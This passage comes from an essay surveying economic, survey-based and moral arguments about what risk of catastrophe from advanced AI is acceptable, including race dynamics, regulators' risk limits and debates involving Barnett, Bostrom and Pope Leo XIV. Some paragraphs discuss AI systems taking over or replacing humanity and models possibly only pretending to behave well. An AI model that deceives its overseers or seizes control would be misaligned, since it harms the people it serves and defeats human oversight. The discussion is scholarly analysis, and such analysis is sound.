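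In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify large government spending on catastrophic risks, even if governments don't value distant generations. For example, a programme that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an expected 340,000 deaths in the United States alone. If preventing each death is worth $10 million, the programme would be worth up to $3.4 trillion.

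In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) checks whether governments behave this way by looking at American spending on asteroid defence. She puts the cost at $3 billion, a generous estimate, and guesses that the programme halved the risk, which reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that prevents an expected 4,080 deaths, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's method would justify spending ten times as much, $7.5 million, to save someone who will be ten years older when the risk arrives.

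Jones may still be right about what governments should spend, since they may be neglecting asteroids. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not do any work on asteroid defence. But Chevalier says people may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths. If so, her comparison suggests that they treat it as less bad than that sum, whereas Jones expected many people to think it worse. The public may also find it hard to judge very small probabilities.

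She also points out that one country's safety spending protects every other country, so each has a reason to let others pay. Apart from the United States and Europe, hardly anyone pays for asteroid defence. The problem could be worse with AI, because countries that hold back may also give up profits, which asteroid defence doesn't require.

### Rivals in a race

A single planner deciding for everyone would stop at the thresholds in these models, but competing companies and countries might not, even if they agreed about the danger. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a catastrophe may have no effect on competitors' decisions when it would hit them all equally.

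Suppose that two rivals can each launch an AI that has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A successful launch is worth 10 to whoever goes first and nothing to the other, and each loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. If one rival launches first, its expected result is 5 − 500, or −495. If it waits and the other launches, its expected result is −500. Launching first is better by 5, and would be even if the loss were a million, because the expected loss is the same whoever launches. Both would still be far better off if neither launched.

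The conclusion depends on the other side launching anyway, with the same risk. If waiting reduced the chance of catastrophe by even one percentage point, the first rival should wait, because it would avoid 10 in expected losses and give up only 5. A larger catastrophe would then be a stronger deterrent. In a 2025 paper that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that restraint can last if rivals choose it before the race begins and the losses from disaster exceed the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because Tan's rivals are already racing and each expects the other to continue.

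*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. It may also depend on who is in charge. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies and governments are less cautious than the public. A leader whose γ is 1 might accept a 33 per cent risk on behalf of people who would accept only 4 per cent.

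Tan proposes two ways to slow a race. If the winner's gains were shared, developers would lose less by coming second, and if developers had to pay for the harm they cause, a reckless launch would be less attractive. No court could collect damages after an extinction, so liability would have to deter developers beforehand. Tan argues that small and large disasters would have the same cause, an AI with the wrong goals, and that a developer who expected to pay for a small one would take precautions that also made a large one less likely.

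## Risks people have accepted and say they would accept

The economic models start from what people pay to avoid small risks and extrapolate to the risk of extinction. Researchers have also tried to learn what risks people accept by counting the deaths people tolerate from existing technologies and by asking people directly.

### Inferring acceptance from deaths

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to work out how safe a technology has to be. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that he assumed society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, past deaths would show what risks people were willing to accept.

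Starr compared the risks and benefits of voluntary activities, such as skiing, and involuntary ones, such as using electric power. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit as what participants spent on a voluntary activity or what an involuntary one added to their incomes. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. If that is right, people should be very reluctant to accept a risk of extinction from AI, because hardly anyone could opt out of it.

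Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations with Starr's own data and got different results in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). His curve for involuntary risk had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no obvious benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with its 1.8th power. Doubling the benefit would justify about 64 times as much involuntary risk but only three and a half times as much voluntary risk. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. The benefits were uncertain too, as Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen got $100 by another method.

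A more basic problem is that people can put up with a risk without agreeing to it. By Starr's method, Americans in 1889 accepted the deaths of railway workers who coupled cars by hand, yet four years later Congress required automatic couplers. Starr could count the law as part of society's trial and error, but then the deaths in any one year may show only how far that process has gone. Workers in British match factories may have breathed phosphorus fumes because they needed the wages. The Luddites refused the machines but could not stop them. Otway and Cohen add that people base their decisions on how large they think a risk is, which accident statistics do not measure.

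### Asking people about familiar risks

Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues tested Starr's conclusions in a 1978 survey, *How safe is safe enough?* They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The respondents considered most of the current risks too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance.

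Surveys of this kind support Starr's view that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. But Slovic and colleagues report that people care about more than whether a risk is voluntary. They also care whether it is familiar, whether they can control it, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether the people it endangers also benefit. They most want governments to reduce the risks they dread. Extinction caused by AI would be new, uncontrollable and fatal to everyone, so it should score very high on dread.

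Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Respondents could call a risk acceptable, say how many times safer the activity would have to be, or say how many times riskier it could be. "Acceptable" meant that extra safety would not be worth its cost. The table gives the average answers of two groups, one that had just rated the risks and one that had just rated the benefits. A number below 1 means the activity could be riskier.

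| Activity | How many times safer it would have to be |
|---|---|
| Police work | 12.4–14.7 |
| Skiing | 7.1–12.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.7–7.9 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5–2.7 |
| Food preservatives | 1.1–1.4 |
| Smoking | 1.0–1.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.7–0.8 |

On the survey's scale, people accepted three to six times as much risk from food preservatives as from skiing. If voluntariness mattered as much as Starr thought, they should have accepted far more from skiing. Yet they were content with roughly the current risk of smoking, which is also voluntary. Each group had only about 40 people, so a few extreme answers could have shifted the averages.

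This survey comes close to asking what risk people would tolerate, but the answers are multiples of the current risk. Researchers can convert those multiples into actual risks for skiing because they can look up how many skiers die. If the public wanted AI to be ten times safer, a developer would still need to know whether the present risk was 10 per cent or one in a million to work out what level of risk that meant.

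### The limits regulators use

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published numerical limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The highest tolerable risk of death is generally 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who face a risk "in the wider interest of society". The regulator considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for either group. Between these limits, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

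HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. Other regulators use different limits. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists figures from 1 in 1,000 a year for Canadian dams to 1 in a million for new Dutch facilities, though they do not all measure the same thing.

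If AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction over the next ten years, spread evenly across those years, each person would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it each year. That equals HSE's limit for workers, and is ten times its limit for the public and 1,000 times the level it considers broadly acceptable.

HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The extinction risk in the example is five times as high and would kill 160 million times as many people. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be 1 in 800 billion a year.

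There are two reasons not to take that last figure literally. HSE based its limit on industrial plants at Canvey Island in the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged only just tolerable, and it warns that the limit may not be appropriate even for the risk of a dam bursting. The 1 per cent is also invented, whereas engineers can estimate the risk of an explosion partly from how often valves and pipes have failed before.

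The comparison may also be unfair to AI, because AI could save lives. HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more. HSE puts the average person's risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year. If AI halved that risk, it would prevent five times as many deaths a year as the extinction risk would be expected to cause. But this calculation treats extinction as a large number of ordinary deaths, and people may not see it that way.

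### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people find human extinction uniquely bad. They surveyed 2,507 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked the outcomes in that order were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction uniquely bad, because that step involves only a quarter as many deaths.

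In the basic version, only about 23 per cent of people found extinction uniquely bad. The figure was about 44 per cent when the victims were zebras, and 47 per cent when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. It also rose when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. A clear majority found extinction uniquely bad when told that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future.

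Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and forget the lost future. Jones expected many people to think extinction worse than the sum of the individual deaths, but most answers to the basic version are consistent with simply counting the dead. They don't show that people think extinction less bad than that sum, as Chevalier suspected.

### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

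In surveys, AI researchers estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but their estimates don't show whether they think the risk is worth taking. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Among those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

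In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups about AI that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that the long-term effect of such AI would be an existential catastrophe. This figure depended heavily on who answered, since the average was 6 per cent among members of a Greek AI association and 24 per cent among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI.

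Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues ran a much larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey is three years old, but researchers still use it as a benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared its results with the answers of 241 AI models. The models learned from human writing, possibly including reports of these surveys, so their answers add little independent evidence.

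Answers to the 2023 survey also depended on the wording of the question. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10 per cent that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The survey assigned the questions at random, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but the result suggests that the estimates are rough.

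Only 15 per cent of the invited researchers took part in the survey. In *FAQ*, Grace argues that worried researchers did not inflate the median, because those who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave 5 per cent. She accepts that it is unclear how much of this probability refers to extinction, since the question also covered disempowerment.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a similar question from a self-selected audience at a Harvard event. Even before the event, they gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the AI researchers. The Harvard question was about "unimpeded" AI progress, which may explain some of the gap.

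The form of the answer can matter even more. Grace describes a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than when the researchers asked another way. A millionfold drop would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million. Grace doubts that the same would happen with AI researchers, partly because those who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates.

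People also find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi note in *Risk within reason* that a risk of 1 in 10 million and one of 1 in 100,000 may seem much the same. For an event that would kill 8 billion people, the first means 800 expected deaths and the second 80,000. A survey that asked people whether they would accept each risk might get nearly the same answers for both.

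### What the public thinks about the pace of AI

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

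Other polls from 2026 also found that most people think AI is advancing too quickly. The share was 63 per cent in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 per cent in early May in YouGov (2026). The answer options offered affect how the remaining responses divide. In Pew's poll, 16 per cent were not sure and 19 per cent thought the pace was about right. In AP-NORC's results, almost no one could have been undecided, and 27 per cent thought the pace was about right.

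These questions do not measure what risk people would accept. Some people may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or data centres, and some who are happy with the pace may believe there is no danger of extinction. In an earlier Fox News poll, voters did have to choose between caution and speed, and eight in ten preferred careful development. But the only advantage of speed mentioned in the question was staying ahead of countries like China. Voters might have answered differently if it had also mentioned curing cancer.

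### Why a survey could not count as consent

None of these surveys measures what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for particular benefits. A researcher could ask whether people would want AI that had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone but would otherwise double their remaining years of life. The answers would help economists, but they might change a great deal if the question gave the risk as "80 million expected deaths" instead of "1 per cent". Respondents would also have to trust that the stated risk and benefit were accurate.

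Even a clear majority in favour would not amount to consent from everyone at risk. A patient who joins a drug trial accepts a risk mainly to themselves and can usually withdraw. If 60 per cent of 2,140 Americans agreed to a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the other 40 per cent would face the same risk, as would children and people in every other country.

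## Moral arguments about imposing costs for the sake of progress

Even if an advance could not have happened without hurting someone, people can disagree about whether it was right to go ahead. The simplest defence is that the benefits outweighed the harm. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's total well-being, can argue that the power loom was justified because, although it ruined many weavers, it gave millions of people cheaper cloth.

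### Winners who could repay the losers

Adding up well-being means comparing one person's happiness with another's, and many economists in the 1930s doubted that anyone could do this scientifically. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the compensation test to avoid the problem. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Kaldor discussed the repeal of the Corn Laws, which threatened landlords' incomes, and thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

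British handloom weavers earned 141 pence a week less in 1820 than in 1806, a loss of about £30 a year. Compensating all 240,000 of them would have cost about £7.3 million a year, roughly 3 per cent of national income at the start of the century. Machines caused only part of the loss, so the people who gained from machines would have owed less than that, and they could probably have afforded it. But the weavers got little beyond poor relief. Parliament did pay a huge sum in compensation when it abolished slavery, but it paid the slaveholders.

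The economist Amartya Sen thought the test was either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody is worse off, and there is little need for a test to justify the change. If they don't, a ruined weaver has little reason to care that they could have. Real payments also change behaviour, as workers' compensation did in American factories, whereas a hypothetical payment gives an employer no reason to fit a safety guard to a machine.

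Hicks offered a better defence, arguing that if a country keeps making changes that pass the test, most people will lose from some and gain from others, and after long enough nearly everyone will probably be better off. This is plausible when the losses are small and fall on different people each time, but not for people who die before they gain, or for a group that loses again and again, as enslaved people did.

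Deaths are another problem for the test. Most people would refuse any sum of money in return for certain death, so an advance would fail if even one victim were known beforehand. But people accept small extra risks for modest pay, so an advance that kills just as many people can pass if nobody can tell in advance who will die.

### Promises to later generations

In *From the Other Shore*, written around the time of the failed revolutions of 1848, the Russian writer Alexander Herzen asked whether people then alive were to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on" (caryatids are statues that serve as columns). He thought an infinitely distant goal was a trap, because if each generation must suffer for the next, no generation ever benefits. He argued that people who work should at least have their wages or some pleasure in the work.

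Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher who admired Herzen, argued that people can be certain of the sacrifice but not of the ideal that is supposed to justify it. Revolutionaries break the eggs and get into the habit of breaking them, he wrote, but "the omelette remains invisible". This is a strong objection to Stalin's collectivisation, since by Allen's estimate industry could have grown nearly as fast without it. It is weaker against mechanised spinning, which produced cheap yarn almost at once. Berlin also accepted that desperate situations might require extreme measures.

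In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would build a world in which everyone was happy if this required torturing a small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. Many readers agree with him, but few technologies require anything like this. The closest cases in medicine are experiments such as those on the children at Willowbrook. If we refused every advance that would kill an innocent person, we would also have to give up smallpox vaccination.

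The sociologist Peter Berger applied similar objections to economic policy in *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974). He compared Brazil, where the economy was growing fast while many of the poor went hungry, with Mao's China, where the state had killed and terrorised people in the name of socialism. Supporters of both models were willing to sacrifice at least one generation, and Berger rejected both. He argued that planners usually know too little to be sure a policy will work, so they should be very wary of policies with high human costs. He also wanted the people affected to have a say in what counted as a problem. Berger later became much more favourable to capitalism, partly because of East Asia's success, so he was objecting to the sacrifice rather than to growth.

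### Acceptable to each person, but when?

Contractualists try to explain when people may put others at risk. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million small benefits do not simply add up to outweigh one person's death.

Suppose a disease will kill 10,000 people in a population of a million, and a vaccine would prevent all those deaths but kill ten people at random. Beforehand, everyone has a good reason to accept the vaccine, because it cuts their risk of death from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Afterwards, ten people are dead, and their families have the strongest kind of complaint. But without the vaccine, 10,000 families would have had the same complaint, so the vaccine seems justified whether we judge it beforehand or afterwards.

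Suppose a machine saves each of a million people an hour of work a week and kills ten of them a year. Many people would take a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year for about 50 free hours, so the machine may be acceptable to everyone before anyone knows who will die. Philosophers call this the ex ante view. On the ex post view, we must also be able to justify the machine to the people it kills, and saving other people an hour a week is a poor justification. But a strict ex post view would also forbid most cars, aircraft and large buildings.

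The ex ante view can allow too much. Researchers might draw ten names from the million and force those people into fatal experiments that will save the other 10,000. Everyone's chances beforehand are the same as with the vaccine, but the experiments resemble those at Willowbrook, except that a lottery selects the subjects. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, answers that each step must be acceptable to each person at the time, and the ten people would have every reason to refuse once the researchers had drawn their names.

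The two views disagree mainly about cases in which nobody can tell in advance who will suffer. In the worst historical cases, people could foresee who the victims would be. Enslaved cotton pickers, and by 1820 most handloom weavers, had no fair chance of benefiting overall, so what happened to them is hard to justify on either view.

### What extinction changes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for at least a billion more, so the 80 million survivors of the first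 war could have a vast number of descendants. In the survey by Schubert and his colleagues, which used a similar comparison, most people disagreed unless the question drew their attention to the future.

Parfit's conclusion depends on the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing 99 per cent, because the main loss is the lives of people who already exist. We can then weigh those lives against others, including those of people who would die of disease while waiting for AI to produce a cure.

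The impersonal view can favour caution, but it can also justify terrible precautions. In 2013 Bostrom argued that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Taken literally, this would allow a government to sacrifice millions of people for a tiny gain in safety. Herzen's objection applies here too, although many more future people stand to benefit.

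Rights can limit both kinds of sacrifice. Someone can consistently hold that AI companies may not risk everyone's life and that governments may not bomb a city to stop them. But few people think such rights are absolute, and many would allow serious coercion to prevent near-certain extinction. The case for coercion is much weaker if it would lower the risk of extinction by only a millionth of a percentage point, since nobody could know whether it had lowered the risk at all.

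### Faster AI for people now alive

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, uses an argument much like Herzen's to support accelerating AI. He thinks faster AI would bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people now alive. He says we struggle to predict what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so we should be very reluctant to impose large, definite harms on the living for benefits that may come over billions of years.

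Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one. A simple count of deaths supports him in both cases. About 62 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If AI could prevent all of those yearly deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

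That threshold is probably too high. Barnett says a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented, but at the current rate only about 620 million people die in ten years from all causes, and AI would not save all of them. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that even if AI could design a new drug instantly, the drug would take at least about seven years to win approval. If AI prevented half of all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by only 0.4 percentage points. The count also treats a ninety-year-old's death as equal to a child's, which makes sense only if AI would give both very long lives.

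Barnett has a separate answer to people who, like Parfit, care about the distant future. An asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth for good, but AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive and build their own civilisation. He says this catastrophe of "replacement" would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive but would not destroy the long future that makes extinction so bad on the impersonal view.

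One reader, David Denkenberger, objected that this works only if a future under AI would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. With so many possible lives at stake, even a small difference in value would be enormous. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now might only delay the loss of human control by a period that is trivial on a cosmic scale. Denkenberger answered that even a 1 per cent chance of keeping control permanently would leave the stakes astronomical, so Barnett could dismiss them only if he were nearly certain that humans will lose control anyway. Another reader noted that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could survive without them. The power stations would then fail, and AI would not replace humanity.

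Barnett also argues that technologies become safe through use, as cars, lifts and anaesthesia did. He says he knows of no clear case in which general caution before a momentous change proved right. Caution did prove right when Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, though on a much smaller scale than he has in mind. In January, he saw no evidence that AI models were only pretending to behave well. The break-in at Hugging Face in July makes good behaviour in ordinary conversations less reassuring, though it does not prove that the models were pretending.

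His last argument is that caution requires coercion, so we should presume in favour of people's freedom to innovate. That presumption is strong when innovators risk their own money or lives, but much weaker when they put everyone else at risk, because other people also have a claim to be left alone.

### The surgeon and the patient

In Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, the patient has severe heart disease and may have only months to live. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are safe.

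He is right that doing without superintelligence is not safe. But the average person in his model has 40 years left, not a few months, so the comparison makes the decision look more urgent than it is for most people.

A surgeon also needs the patient's consent. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objected that its calculations leave out the patient's preferences and in effect let a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. People want things that a count of healthy years doesn't include, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that analysing the trade-offs could help the patient choose. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it means the result cannot justify operating before asking the patient.

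With AI, the patients would also have to agree with one another. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it didn't kill them. Someone with 5 years left would gain years of life on average if the risk of death were below 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25 per cent. An old person who wanted to take a 50 per cent risk would have to impose it on the young as well.

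In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people, if offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, would think the question was mad, though old or ill people might answer differently.

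Majority approval would give a launch more legitimacy than a decision by a few companies, though the minority still would not have consented. Opponents of a pause can reply that dying patients have not consented to waiting either, but consent mainly protects people from what others do to them. It does not usually entitle a patient to a treatment that endangers other people.

Häggström also objects to Bostrom's choice to consider only people now alive. He has reservations about the opposite view too, and wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's calculation about a millionth of a percentage point literally. Bostrom's conclusion was less of a reversal than it looked. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his earlier book *Superintelligence*, already notes that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology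 might save people who would otherwise die.

Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but left it for future work that "might never get done". He thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives each theory influence according to how plausible it seems, but he does not claim that the view is correct. He also says governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally.

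A critic in the same discussion replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic has the better argument. Many people alive today want humanity to continue, so even someone who counts only their interests has a reason to give its survival extra weight. The critic also argued that if earlier generations had accepted the opposing argument, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago.

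Other readers said the surgery comparison leaves out the possibility that a few powerful people will control superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. They also said that many people, religious or not, do not want the radically longer life the operation is supposed to provide.

### Dignity and "necessary sacrifices"

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of church teaching) about AI and the human person, Pope Leo XIV (2026) rejects the idea that large enough benefits can justify using people. He signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of industrial workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

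Leo XIV argues that a person's worth does not depend on what they achieve or produce, and that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. He warns that people who see the human being as something to perfect or surpass will more easily consider some lives less worthy. They may then begin to justify "necessary sacrifices" and place the burden on the most vulnerable.

Leo XIV also rejects the compensation test's order of events, in which a country first gets richer and then decides whether to help the losers. He says governments should make growth inclusive from the outset instead of waiting for its benefits to reach the poor "eventually". He does not count it as true progress if some people become better off by shifting burdens onto the most disadvantaged communities or later generations. He accepts that every real transition is disruptive, but says that the pursuit of profit cannot justify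 systematically sacrificing jobs, and that workers should not have to bear the whole burden of adapting.

He still welcomes technological progress that relieves suffering, and describes adopting AI more slowly, where necessary, as responsible care for the human family. He also mentions people who already suffer for AI, including poorly paid data labellers and children who crush rock for the minerals that computers need.

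In the encyclical, Leo XIV apologises for slavery. He acknowledges that popes once helped to legitimise it and that the Church did not condemn it absolutely until the nineteenth century. He concludes that a society can think itself civilised while failing to see its own victims. This is a good reason to distrust any generation, including our own, when it judges that the harm it does to others is acceptable.

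His principles are harder to apply when delay also harms people. The old and the sick are among the most vulnerable, and they have the most to lose if a cure comes late. A rule against shifting burdens onto the weak does not settle whether to put the interests of the old and the sick ahead of those of the children a reckless launch might kill.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

If researchers established that a five-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, Barnett should, by his own reasoning, support it. The pause would prevent 800 million expected deaths, and about 310 million people would die during the wait. He opposes a pause mainly because he believes that the risk is very low and that waiting would barely reduce it. Both are factual beliefs that better evidence could change.

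If researchers instead found that a ten-year pause would cut the risk by only one point, Barnett would reject the pause, while someone who gave full weight to future generations might still accept it. Even if they agreed on every estimate, they could disagree about the pause because they value possible future people differently.

The argument over replacing humans with AI involves both facts and values. Whether AI systems could be conscious, and whether humans would eventually lose control anyway, are questions of fact, though nobody yet has a reliable way to answer them. But someone could be convinced that AI systems would lead happy, conscious lives and still think human extinction would be a terrible loss. Leo XIV says that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", and he does not make this depend on how well the replacements would live.

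Leo XIV and Bostrom both want to relieve suffering, but they also disagree about ageing. Bostrom treats it as a fatal condition to cure, while Leo XIV lists old age among the limits through which people mature. Medical research could establish whether a cure is possible, but not how much a life of 1,400 years would be worth.

Consent is mostly a question of values. A worldwide vote could show whether most people wanted to take the risk, but not whether they had the right to impose it on everyone else.
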